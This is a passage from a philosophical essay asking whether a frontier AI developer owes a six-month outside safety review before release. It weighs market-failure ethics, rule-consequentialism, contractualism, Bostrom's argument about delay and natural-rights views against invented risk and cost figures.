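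For the review to do more harm than good, its side effects would have to do nearly $70 billion in harm. The most plausible side effect is that impatient customers would switch to a rival's unreviewed model and make a disaster there more likely. A developer should try to estimate that effect, as part of the wider problem of what it owes when its competitors take no precautions. But the mere possibility of side effects is a weak reason to ignore a large, known danger.

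### Harms that an efficient market allows

Endörfer and Larue object that even a perfect market permits terrible harm. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, and Bob, who grows a new blue variety. Red apples go out of fashion, their price collapses, and Ann starves while Bob prospers. The outcome may have been Pareto-efficient both before and after the change. Nobody exploited a market failure, so on Heath's approach nobody did anything wrong.

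Economists distinguish harms like Ann's, which people suffer through a change in prices, from harms like pollution, which do not work through prices. Heath argues that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh harms like Ann's, and that a government can redistribute money to the losers. Endörfer and Larue reply that in their example the shift to blue apples brings no overall gain that could outweigh Ann's death. Redistribution would help her, but it might take more from Bob than he had gained, which would conflict with Heath's argument that markets leave everyone better off.

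An illustrator whose clients switch to an AI model is in a position like Ann's. On Heath's approach, the developer owes the illustrator nothing for the lost work, which may be a real omission. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2022) discusses Abraham Singer's related criticism that the approach is wrong to give managers no duties based on equality. These criticisms are about harms that the approach overlooks, but Heath's account does count the deaths in the review case as an externality, because they would come from the model itself and not from a fall in anyone's prices.

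### Whether the approach asks too much or too little

Endörfer and Larue think the approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough in real markets. Their example is a factory that dumps toxic waste in a river. The efficient amount of pollution may not be zero, because people downstream might prefer some pollution and cheaper goods to a clean river and more expensive ones. To act efficiently, the factory would have to know exactly how much pollution they would accept and at what price, which only a perfect market would reveal, and no such market exists.

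A developer likewise can't know what 8 billion people would pay for a slightly smaller chance of being killed. But it can see that one option is far better than another without finding the exact optimum. In the review case, the benefit is 24 times what the owners lose. Even if the value of a life were a twentieth of the invented figure, the review would still be worth more than $3 billion. When benefit and cost are close, the approach gives no clear answer, and a developer that makes an honest mistake has probably done nothing wrong.

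Rauterberg calls the demands utopian because of what they would cost. He imagines ExxonMobil's managers pricing the company's products at their full cost to society, including $85 for each ton of carbon dioxide. The share price would plummet, and the owners would soon replace the managers. That prediction is fair, but it doesn't show that selling underpriced oil is permissible. The review is also a much smaller sacrifice, since Exxon would be repricing nearly everything it sells, while the developer would give up $3 billion, or 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion.

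The charge that the approach asks too little starts from a concession by Heath, who admits that real markets never reach full efficiency and writes that markets are justified by ordinary exchanges that leave both sides better off. Endörfer and Larue reply that this standard is far too easy to meet. People who buy from a monopolist at an inflated price are still better off than if they had bought nothing, yet the monopolist is exploiting a market failure. In the review case, the developer and its customers gain from an early release, while everyone else bears the risk. If a benefit to buyer and seller were enough, the developer could release its model at once. Heath therefore needs a separate duty to minimise externalities, which his 2023 restatement includes.

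Endörfer and Larue also doubt that the duties have any moral force in a real economy. On their reading, the force comes from the promise of a fully efficient market, which companies can't bring about however well they behave. But cutting expected deaths from 8,000 to 800 is a gain even if the rest of the economy stays as inefficient as before. The objection does succeed against anyone who thinks the developer should get a review in order to perfect the market. A better reason for the review is to protect the people the developer would otherwise put at risk.

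Their own proposal comes close to that reason. It lets companies make any deal that both sides expect to benefit from, so long as they don't discriminate and don't exploit market failures that will foreseeably put severe and unjustifiable burdens on third parties. This covers companies that should have known about the harm as well as those that did. The proposal suits the review case better than exact efficiency does, because it doesn't require putting a price on a life and the developer has already found the danger.

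But it also raises a difficulty that does not arise with the $72 billion sum. Endörfer and Larue hold that a company must be able to justify its conduct to each individual, not to people in the aggregate, and each individual faces a risk of only one in a million. Whether that is a severe burden depends on whether one judges it ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to those who die. Endörfer and Larue leave that choice open.

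### Whether efficiency is the right value when lives are at stake

The $72 billion calculation isn't strictly about Pareto efficiency. A change is a Pareto improvement only if it leaves nobody worse off. The review makes the owners worse off, and an early release makes its victims worse off, so the Pareto standard doesn't favour either. Regulators commonly use a looser standard, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Rauterberg thinks this is the standard Heath's approach really needs, because almost every major policy, even a law against fraud, leaves someone worse off.

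An early release clearly fails the Kaldor–Hicks standard. It is worth $3 billion to the owners, or about 38 cents for every person in the world, but the added risk to each person is valued at $9, using the invented value of a life. The owners couldn't afford to pay everyone to accept that risk. But the standard requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If an early release were worth $80 billion to the owners and customers together, it would pass, even though the victims would get nothing and no payment could help those who died.

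Many people would find that result repellent. But weighing deaths against benefits can't always be wrong. Governments could save lives by setting a speed limit of 20 miles an hour on every road, and hardly anyone thinks they must. The review case differs from driving in who benefits. Most people endangered by traffic also use the roads, while many of the people at risk from the model would never use it and might gain nothing from its early release. Adding up the total harms and benefits ignores this difference.

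Choosing a value for a life also involves a moral judgment. Economists often estimate this value from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and poor people can pay less. A regulator that used each person's own figure would count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss. Using $10 million for everyone avoids this, but the justification is that people's lives matter equally, which is a principle of fairness rather than efficiency.

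Mejia and Mass complain more generally that Heath settles most conflicts between efficiency and ordinary morality in favour of efficiency. They cite his argument that dishonesty in sales is permissible unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers avoid trading. They answer that a customer has a grievance against a lying salesperson even if the market carries on as before. Similarly, if inefficiency is the only thing wrong with releasing a model that kills people, the developer has only wasted society's resources, but it is much more natural to think that it has wronged the people killed.

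Heath could meet much of this by using efficiency only to decide which everyday duties business is exempt from. Pouryousefi's (2023) review of *Ethics for Capitalists* describes the approach as offering business a "selective exemption" from everyday morality. The baker has no duty to protect a rival's living because the gains from competition depend on that exemption, but they don't depend on exempting anyone from the duty not to endanger strangers. Outside the exemption, everyday morality still applies, including whatever it implies about wronging the people at risk.

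On this reading the approach is easier to defend, but it doesn't explain what grounds the developer's duty, because the duty not to endanger people already existed. It only removes the excuse that a company in a competitive market may put profit first because everyone gains in the end. That still matters when a frontier developer defends its profits by pointing to the benefits of markets, since the developer has already accepted the approach's premises.

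Pouryousefi, however, doubts Heath's premise that "we accept" the inequality and hard dealing of competitive markets in return for the wealth they create. Pouryousefi finds little support in the book for such an agreement and asks whose views count towards it. This question is especially relevant in the review case, where the 8 billion people at risk include many who have gained little from the markets that developers compete in. Heath's fallback is a form of rule-consequentialism, the view that good rules are those with the best results. If he has to rely on it, the ideal regulator's rule binds a company only if a rule's results can make it binding before anyone has enacted it.

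## Rules chosen for their results, or by hypothetical agreement

Brad Hooker, a philosopher at the University of Reading, has given one of the fullest recent defences of the view that a rule's good results can make it binding before anyone enacts it. T.M. Scanlon of Harvard also bases duties on rules that nobody has enacted, but he chooses the rules by whether people could reasonably object to them. Neither theory depends on a regulator or on the benefits of markets.

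### Hooker's code

According to act-consequentialism, an act is wrong if some other act would have done more good. Rule-consequentialists instead choose rules by their results and hold that an act is wrong if those rules forbid it. In Hooker's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), the best code of rules is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation accepted it, and an act is wrong if and only if that code forbids it.

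Expected value is calculated like expected deaths, but it counts every good or bad outcome. So a developer that skips the review does wrong even in the 999 cases out of 1,000 in which no harm results. The probabilities must be those the available evidence supports, so a developer can't justify skipping the review by being optimistic.

Hooker says "overwhelming majority", meaning roughly 90%, because a code for a world where everyone behaved well would need no rules about people who don't. He imagines teaching the code to new generations so that existing bad habits don't count in their own favour. Otherwise, the difficulty of talking people out of sexist rules would count against a better code. Likewise, in the review case, it doesn't matter that the industry would find reviews hard to get used to.

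Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World* reports that Hooker, in his 2000 book, measured value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and subtracted the burden of getting people to absorb the code. That burden keeps the rules short, so no sensible code for all humanity would contain a clause about six-month reviews of AI models. But it might well require anyone about to do something that could kill a great many people to have it checked first by somebody with no stake in the answer, since that rule is easy to learn and few people would ever need it.

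Suppose each of the five developers in the review case has a finished model with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The expected deaths are 40,000 if they all release now and 4,000 if they all follow the rule. At the invented value of $10 million a life, the 36,000 lives saved are worth $360 billion. A code that let developers skip the review would have to bring benefits of that size to do as well.

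Even act-consequentialists mostly agree that people should not decide by calculating case by case, because they often lack the information, can't easily get it and make mistakes in their own favour. Other people would also stop trusting them. These are reasons for developers to follow a rule rather than each calculate for its own model. Bias is a particular worry when a company stands to lose $3 billion by finding its own model dangerous. A rule that gives the checking to outsiders takes the calculation away from the party most likely to get it wrong.

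### The charge of rule worship

An old objection to rule-consequentialism is that its supporters would follow their rules even when the result was obviously disastrous. Suppose a new virus is spreading and the developer's unreleased model could design a vaccine, but 2 million people would die if the developer waited six months for the review. A developer that waited anyway would be worshipping a rule that was meant to save lives.

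Hooker answers that the best code also contains a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. Under that rule, the developer should release its model, at least to the people making vaccines. He adds that this doesn't turn his theory back into act-consequentialism, because the exception applies only when far more is at stake on one side than the other.

The objection is harder to answer when breaking the rule would do only slightly more good than following it. Suppose that waiting for the review would cause 8,000 deaths by slowing medical progress, while the review would prevent 7,200 expected deaths. Releasing now would save 800 more people, presumably too few for the rule about disasters to apply, so the code still requires the review. Critics find it incoherent to choose rules for their good results and then follow them when breaking them would have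 better results.

Hooker replies that the theory does not commit its followers to producing the most good on every occasion. They can aim instead to act in ways they can defend impartially. He also argues that a rule with many exceptions gives people too many chances to persuade themselves that one applies. This answer works better for real developers than for the invented one, because a real company's estimates of both numbers would be off by far more than 800, and its errors would probably favour release. But if somebody knew the figures, it would be hard to explain to the 800 why the rule mattered more.

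The rule about disasters is vague, and Hooker admits that its boundary may be indeterminate. A developer could abuse it by calling almost anything a disaster, including a rival's success. But skipping the review creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of 8 million deaths, so a developer that invokes the rule also has to count the danger from its own model.

### The argument that delay costs lives

The virus example is one case of a more general argument that every month of delay also has victims. The strongest recent version comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to wide attention. Because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence is like having a risky operation for severe heart disease, rather than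 like playing Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares two life expectancies. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. A launch with probability x of killing everyone gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

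Those limits come from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all, and hardly anyone who wants a six-month review wants to block the model forever. Bostrom's timing models are more relevant. In them, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting, but waiting makes the launch safer. On his figures, a six-month review that removes nine-tenths of the danger is worth the wait if an immediate launch has more than about a 1.3% chance of killing everyone. In the review case, each person's risk is one in a million.

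If the developer's model really would end ageing, six months of delay would mean about 31 million deaths, and the 7,200 that the review prevents would hardly matter. Much more modest benefits are enough to reverse the answer:

| Lives the model would save each day | Deaths from a six-month delay | Effect of the review on total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7,200 fewer |
| 10 | about 1,800 | about 5,400 fewer |
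| 40 | 7,300 | 100 more |
| 1,000 | 182,500 | about 175,300 more |

Saving forty lives a day would prevent about one in 4,000 of the world's deaths, a modest result for a system that could speed up medicine. If all five developers waited together, the break-even point would be about 200 lives a day. The argument therefore deserves a proper answer, even from people who think Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is fanciful.

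Part of the answer is that delaying a release doesn't usually delay every benefit. The relevant figure is the number of lives the new model would save beyond those that existing models already save. A developer can also let hospitals and drug researchers use the model under supervision during the review. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach everyone. But a cure that starts its trials six months late may also arrive six months late, which weakens this reply.

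Bostrom's result also depends on counting only people who already exist. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* argued that preventing extinction is worth far more than faster technology, because of all the people who could live later. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, opposes that reasoning. This dispute matters much less for a disaster that kills 8 million people and leaves the rest of humanity to recover.

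Even under his own assumptions, Bostrom supports safety work. He expects researchers to learn most in the first months after a powerful system exists, when they can test it directly, so his models often favour a pause of months or a few years at that stage. In one model, the developer tests the system repeatedly and launches early if it passes or late if it fails. This does better than fixing a launch date in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also worries less about a leading developer using some of its lead to pause than about a government moratorium, because the developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up.

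In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing rather than caution, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about surviving to 65. By Bostrom's reckoning, older people should generally want an earlier launch than the young, but that preference depends on how likely they think the launch is to kill them.

A rule-consequentialist asks what code would work best over many releases by many companies. A rule that let developers skip the review whenever they expected their model to save more lives than it endangered would work badly, because nearly all of them would expect that. A better rule would fit the length of the review to the danger and let urgent medical uses go first. Hooker's priority for the worst off might shorten the review further. Bostrom points out that the old, sick and poor have the most to gain from speed and the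 least to lose. This assumes that the benefits reach them, which is far from certain for the poor.

### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's theory, contractualism, does not add up benefits and harms across people as Hooker's does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Unlike Rawls's imagined choosers, the people in Scanlon's test know who they are and how each principle would affect them. They also want to be able to justify themselves to one another, so they drop an objection when they see that every alternative would be worse for somebody else.

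Each person may object only on their own behalf. To test a principle, we compare the strongest individual complaint against it with the strongest against each alternative, and many small complaints don't add up to a large one. Scanlon's example is a choice between letting an innocent person suffer electric shocks and interrupting a sports broadcast that millions are enjoying. However many viewers there are, none has a complaint nearly as strong as the victim's.

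Contractualists can't use the review's total benefit of $72 billion, which was 8 billion people's gains of $9 each. The review costs the company 0.3% of its value, so a shareholder with $1 million in the company would lose $3,000. When complaints are compared one at a time, the strongest complaint against skipping the review is worth $9, while a fairly ordinary complaint against doing it is worth $3,000.

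That seems to be an argument for releasing the model. Whether it is depends on when one compares the complaints.

### Before the release and after the disaster

The $9 figure comes from judging the risk ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. Skipping the review raises everyone's chance of dying by nine in ten million. People accept risks of that size all the time, for instance to save a few minutes on a journey.

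The complaint is much stronger when judged ex post, by what happens to those who turn out to suffer the harm. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios, and disaster strikes in ten of them if the developer releases now but in only one if it waits for the review. In nine scenarios, then, 8 million people die who would have lived if the developer had done the review. Each of them can object to losing a whole life so that a shareholder could keep $3,000. On a strict ex post view, this objection keeps its full force however unlikely the disaster was, so the developer must do the review.

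But the same reasoning lets victims object to any release at all, because in one of the 10,000 the disaster happens despite the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia's contractualism entry gives the example of Bob, a city dweller killed by a careful driver. Driving has made his life better in many ways, but not by enough to make up for an early death, so he seems able to reject any principle that permits driving. Over a lifetime, almost any useful activity in a large population will kill somebody. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists can't escape this problem. On Fried's account, many of their principles for avoiding it amount to adding up harms under another name, while the rest would forbid nearly all ordinary activity if applied consistently.

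### Frick's defence of the ex ante view

In his 1998 book Scanlon judged complaints ex post, but he and most other contractualists now favour either the ex ante view or a mixture. Johann Frick gave the fullest defence of the ex ante view in 2015. In one of his examples, a million children will die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If the doctors choose the second, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die.

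On an ex post view, the doctors must choose the first, because a death is much worse than a limp. Frick thinks they may choose the second. It is the better bet for every child, so the doctors can justify it to each of them, and a parent deciding for one child might well choose it too. The argument does not rely on adding up benefits across children.

One worry is that the same reasoning could excuse almost anything, so long as everyone had faced the risk beforehand. Frances Kamm's ambulance cases illustrate the problem. Many people think a city may let its ambulances speed if that saves five patients for each pedestrian killed. But they don't think it may forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if five patients would die because the ambulance stopped. Frick responds by breaking a policy into steps and requiring that each step be justifiable to everyone at the time it is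 taken. A driver who sees the pedestrian can't justify driving on by citing the odds everyone faced that morning.

The same test would limit what a frontier developer could claim. Suppose it released a model when everyone's risk was one in a million, and its engineers later saw that the model was about to cause a disaster in a particular city. The developer couldn't justify letting the disaster happen by telling the people there that the release had been a fair gamble. It would have to shut the model down, even at great cost to itself.

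But Frick's vaccine is a good bet for the children who bear the risk. In the review case, the gain from early release goes to shareholders, and the people at risk get nothing. An ex ante view can therefore permit the release only by weighing one person's $3,000 against another's $9, which is much less attractive than showing that a policy is good for everyone.

### What the ex post side replies

Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has implications that contractualists, and many others who reject consequentialism, would find very hard to accept. The contractualism entry describes an example by Sophia Reibetanz that has such an implication. A hundred workers are in a field with one buried mine, which will certainly injure one of them. Only Z can disarm it, and doing so will give Z pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each worker has only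 a 1% chance of suffering it, so each worker's complaint, discounted by that chance, is a tenth of Z's. On the ex ante view, Z may therefore leave the mine in place, even though one worker is certain to suffer the worse harm.

The review case has the same structure, with 8 billion people in the field.

Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a third option. He would let contractualists discount complaints for objective risk, a chance that really exists in the world, but not for epistemic risk, which only reflects what people don't know. A coin not yet tossed involves objective risk, but once it has landed under somebody's hand, only epistemic risk remains. It isn't clear which kind a finished AI model involves. Some of the danger depends on what users will do, but much of it may already be fixed in the trained system, undiscovered. If so, the developer can't discount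 the victims' complaints by citing odds of 1 in 1,000, since those odds partly reflect how little it has looked for the danger.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, instead works within the ex post view. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected deaths are the same. Zameska argues that a contractualist should destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain nobody to justify the choice to.

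This distinction would help a developer only with people who may never be born. Zameska treats the person facing the revolver as definite even though the gun probably won't fire. Everyone the model endangers today is like that person, even though a disaster will probably never harm them.

### A broader principle about precautions

The best contractualist argument for the review probably rests on principles for risky activities in general, rather than on comparing $9 with $3,000. The contractualism entry discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, gets nothing from air travel and dies when debris falls on him. He seems entitled to reject a principle that allows flying. The entry suggests asking instead about principles that cover all risky activities. Jeb does gain from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own aims, and that freedom has to include some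 risk to others.

This explains why people may fly and drive, but only with care. Bob's complaint fails in part because the driver wasn't speeding or drunk. Everyone has reason to want the freedom to impose some risks on others, and to want people who do so to take precautions that require little money or effort compared with the activity. Hardly anyone needs the freedom to skip those precautions. For a company worth $1 trillion, a review that costs 0.3% of its value is closer to obeying the speed limit than to giving up driving.

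Scanlon's own rescue principle supports the same conclusion. It says that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when doing so would take a slight or even moderate sacrifice. The developer has a stronger reason to act than a rescuer, because its own product creates the danger. Its shareholders also chose to invest and can sell, while the people at risk can't avoid the danger. Contractualists consider how a burden comes to fall on someone as well as its size, so they can give weight to this difference without adding up burdens across people. Whether the people at risk would have to consent is a separate question about rights.

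A critic could object that the words "cost little compared with" bring back the adding up across people that contractualists wanted to avoid. The objection has some force, because judging whether a precaution costs little means comparing its cost with something, and the danger to any one person is tiny. But a person can add up the risks in their own life without adding anyone else's. Someone exposed to 1,000 unreviewed releases like this one over a lifetime would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from them, compared with 1 in 10,000 if developers did the reviews, and would have a serious complaint. Few shareholders would have $1 million in every company responsible, so their losses would not grow at the same rate.

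### Adding a benefit from early release

Now suppose that an early release would also improve medical care for everyone, cutting each person's chance of dying over the six months by two in a million, which comes to 16,000 lives worldwide. Skipping the review adds 0.9 in a million to each person's risk. The ex ante view now firmly favors release, because it is a better bet for each of the 8 billion people and nobody has a complaint that could defeat it. The case now resembles Frick's vaccine case.

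Ex post, the verdict is hard to state. If the developer waits, 16,000 people die who would have lived. If it doesn't, there is a small chance that 8 million people die whom the review would have saved. Every victim on either side loses a life, so the strongest individual complaints are equal. Contractualists can break such ties by matching claims one to one. If a lifeguard can reach either a rock with one swimmer or a rock with five, the claims of one swimmer on each rock balance, and the unmatched claims of the other four favor the second rock. Using this method here requires deciding whether to count the 8 million in full or discount them by probability to 7,200. Counting them in full would let a large enough catastrophe outweigh certain deaths, however unlikely the catastrophe was. Discounting them gives the answer a consequentialist would have given at the start.

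The ex ante view does worst when the benefit goes to very few people. Suppose that a single patient's chance of survival would rise by 10 percentage points if the model came out today, and nobody else would benefit. The patient's complaint against waiting is more than 100,000 times as strong as anyone else's complaint against release. If complaints are compared one by one, the patient's prevails, and the model is released at a cost of 7,200 expected deaths to save an expected tenth of a life. A defender can answer that contractualism covers only part of morality, as Scanlon agrees, and that the number of deaths matters in some other part. That may be right, but then the requirement to do the review comes from that other part.

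### If the disaster would kill everyone

Many people who worry about frontier AI have human extinction in mind, not 8 million deaths. If the 1 in 1,000 danger were to everyone alive, each person's risk from skipping the review would be nine in 10,000, worth $9,000 on the invented figures. That is more than the shareholder's $3,000, so even the simplest ex ante comparison would require the review.

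Ex post, a single victim's complaint is no stronger if everyone else dies too. Contractualists also have difficulty with the loss many people think matters most, the generations who would never live. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns 2017) lists four possible reasons against extinction. It would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring suffering or death to those alive, and cause them psychological trauma. Only the last two count for a contractualist, because only they give a particular person a complaint. People who never exist can't object, and the end of civilisation as such doesn't burden any particular person.

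Contractualists must still consider the future. Somebody born in 2100 could reasonably reject a principle that let a company leave radioactive waste under their town, and a developer whose model left lasting damage would owe the same person a justification. The gap concerns only people who would never be born because of extinction. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick, in separate papers, simply assume that such people have no claims.

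Whether future generations count matters less for the developer than one might expect. A model that might kill everyone endangers 8 billion living people, and their objections are enough to require a six-month review. Future generations matter when the precaution requires a much greater sacrifice. If a developer had to choose between a tiny remaining risk of extinction and decades without a cure for cancer, a consequentialist who counts future lives might tell it to wait, while a contractualist might well have to side with the patients.

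### Where the theories agree and where they part

| Version of the review case | Hooker's code | Ex ante complaints | Ex post complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owners gain from early release | Review | Release, unless one asks about precautions in general | Review |
| Everyone's risk of dying falls by two in a million | Unclear, since 8,800 lives may or may not count as a disaster | Release | Tied, then depends on how one counts the 8 million |
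| One patient gains 10 percentage points | Review | Release | Review, once numbers break the tie |
| Disaster would kill everyone, and only the owners gain | Review | Review | Review |

If the only gain from an early release is money, both theories require the review, as long as the contractualist judges ex post or asks about precautions in general. A frontier developer that wants to defend releasing early therefore has to show that doing so would benefit people outside the company.

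Derek Parfit thought the two theories needn't conflict. In *On What Matters* he argued that an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by principles that would have the best results, that everyone could will to be universal laws, and that nobody could reasonably reject. To reach this conclusion he dropped Scanlon's restriction that people may object only for themselves, and let them appeal to how good or bad an outcome is overall. The 8 billion gains of $9 would then count together, and the contractualist would support the review for the same reason as Hooker. Many contractualists would say that Parfit had given up what made their theory worth having, though judging by the case of the single patient, they would also gain something from the change.

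The economist John Harsanyi got from agreement to consequences another way, by having people choose rules without knowing which person they would turn out to be. With an equal chance of being anyone, they would compare an average gain of $9 from the review with an average loss of 38 cents in profit, and would choose the review even without any sense of duty. But their ignorance has the same effect as adding up everyone's gains and losses, and it doesn't explain why a shareholder who does know who they are should accept the result.

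### Whether the rule is the ground or only a test

Hooker holds that the ideal code is the ground of duty, the thing that makes it binding. Many consequentialists accept the same rules only as a guide to decisions, and think an act is wrong because of its own bad consequences. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules and then give rules no part in determining what is right.

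That may show a tension in his opponents' position, but it doesn't explain how a code that nobody has accepted could make anything wrong. The good results of general acceptance don't exist without it, and whether the duty survives when competitors break the rule is a large separate question. Hooker's preferred argument for his theory begins with people's considered moral beliefs rather than with results. He argues that the theory fits those beliefs, and gives them an impartial justification, better than its rivals do. If that is the argument, the code is a good way of identifying wrong acts, and one can accept it while thinking that those acts are wrong for more familiar reasons, such as the danger to other people.

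Scanlon also holds that being unjustifiable to others is what wrongness consists in, not just a test for it. The danger of the model and the modest burden of the review explain why the developer couldn't justify an early release to the people it endangers, and the release's wrongness is that it can't be justified to them. This version of hypothetical agreement largely avoids Dworkin's complaint about the painting, because it requires only that the developer answer to those people and doesn't hold it to a bargain it never made.

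Critics reply that reasonable rejection doesn't explain why acts are wrong. If people can reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, they must already know which acts are wrong. Contractualists answer that people can object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not because it permits wrongs. Wrongness is then the result of comparing those burdens. This avoids the circularity, but it makes the burdens look like the real ground. It seems more natural to say that the developer wrongs people by exposing them to death for no good reason than by acting on a principle they could reject.

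Contractualists have a good reason to keep the reference to other people. An earthquake that killed 8 million people would be as bad for its victims as the AI disaster, but only the victims of the unreviewed model would have a complaint against someone, namely its developer. A theory that only counts deaths has trouble explaining that difference. The idea of owing people a justification explains it well, whether or not hypothetical agreement creates the duty.

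Neither theory settles details such as the exact length of a review. Several codes with slightly different review periods would probably have about the same expected value, and no one could reasonably reject a five-month review in favour of a six-month one. Hooker breaks such ties by choosing the code closest to conventional morality, which has no rule about how long to test an AI model. A developer that gets a serious outside check and finishes it in five months has done what either theory can require.

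## Rights against being put at risk, and consent

If an unreviewed release is wrong because it endangers other people, a theory of duty may not need an imagined code or agreement. On the natural-rights view, people already have a claim not to be endangered, whatever rules they would have chosen.

The view goes back to John Locke, who thought people had duties to one another even without a government. He wrote in *Two Treatises of Government* that because nobody is by nature anyone else's superior, "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". The longer passage in Liberty Fund's *John Locke on the rights to life, liberty, and property* adds a duty to preserve the rest of mankind as far as one can. That duty lapses when a person's own survival is at stake, but the passage allows killing only to punish offenders. So the threat of ruin might excuse a developer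 for failing to rescue strangers, but not for killing them.

Locke thought people had these duties partly because they belong to the God who made them. Modern defenders of the duties mostly rely on equality. Either way, the duty rests on a fact about the people at risk, so it needs no statute. But Locke's rule prohibits harm, and the developer in the review case has a 999 in 1,000 chance of harming nobody.

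### Nozick on paying for risk

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins with rights like Locke's, which exist before any state and limit what states may do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). Nozick pictured them as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without permission. In this tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so small harms count. But nearly everything people do carries a small chance of harming someone, and he saw no principled way to say how large that chance must be to violate a right.

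He set out three ways a society could treat a risky act. It could prohibit the act and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results. It could permit the act provided the risk-taker compensates those who suffer harm. Or it could permit the act provided the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed to the danger.

Compensating people for harm lets useful activities go on, but it can leave some harms unpaid and treat the victim unfairly. Suppose a stranger announces that he may break a man's arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does. Even if the money would fully make up for the injury, the man will spend the month afraid. So will other people who know that the law permits such attacks, and nobody will pay them for their fear. The arrangement is also unfair because the man could have asked for more than the cost of a broken arm if the stranger had needed his permission.

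Death is even harder to compensate, because the victim can't collect. Nozick suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to the compensation their estates would receive if they were killed. This might work for accidents that kill a few people, since the buyer and the payer both survive, but it doesn't work for the disasters that frontier developers worry about, which could kill the buyer and the payer too.

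| Invented figures, at $10 million a death | Disaster would kill 8 million | Disaster would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk if the developer releases now | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Payment to each person beforehand | $10 | $10,000 |
| Total paid beforehand | $80 billion | $80 trillion |
| Owed after a disaster | $80 trillion | Nobody left to pay or collect |

Payment afterwards fails in both columns, because a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Nozick raised this problem about risk-takers who can't pay, asking, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" Payment beforehand is more promising for the smaller disaster, since a trillion-dollar company could conceivably raise the $80 billion needed to pay 8 billion people $10 each. But it would have to find and pay them all, and anyone who would have refused the $10 would bear the risk anyway. No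 company could afford the advance payment for a danger to everyone.

Nozick also considered when people who forbid a risky activity owe compensation to those they stop. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, so people who forbid it for their own safety should compensate that person for the loss. But he thought the neighbours of a factory owe its owner nothing for stopping a dangerous manufacturing process, because an owner who has other ways to make a profit is not at a special disadvantage. A frontier developer with older models to sell is in much the same position. So even Nozick's theory, with its strong property rights, gives the developer no claim to compensation if somebody stops the release.

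### Whether a risk that harms nobody wrongs anyone

A drunk driver who gets home safely has presumably done something wrong, and it seems natural for a pedestrian the car nearly hit to say "you wronged me". The legal philosopher John Oberdiek tried to explain why in a 2012 article, comparing imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps on the trap, it takes away the safe option of walking there, which reduces people's freedom to shape their own lives.

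Anthony Sebok, reviewing the article for Jotwell, doubted that this works once the danger has passed. If someone secretly points a revolver with one bullet at a man eating dinner, pulls the trigger and hits an empty chamber, the man has the same options afterwards as before. A commenter on the review added that a gun aimed at a seated person removes only the option of sitting still, while a device that kills the person for moving removes every other option. If risks are judged by the options they remove, the device should be much worse, but it hardly seems so to someone who plans to stay in the chair.

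The trap comparison also fits a frontier model poorly, since people can't avoid the model's danger by walking somewhere else. In his later book, *Imposing Risk*, Oberdiek argues that the size of a risk depends on how one describes the act. A parked car seems harmless if the description leaves out the explosives in it. According to Jotwell's review of the book, Oberdiek holds that people have a moral duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to others, given the evidence. A developer whose tests have revealed a deadly danger therefore can't assess the release as if it were a routine software update.

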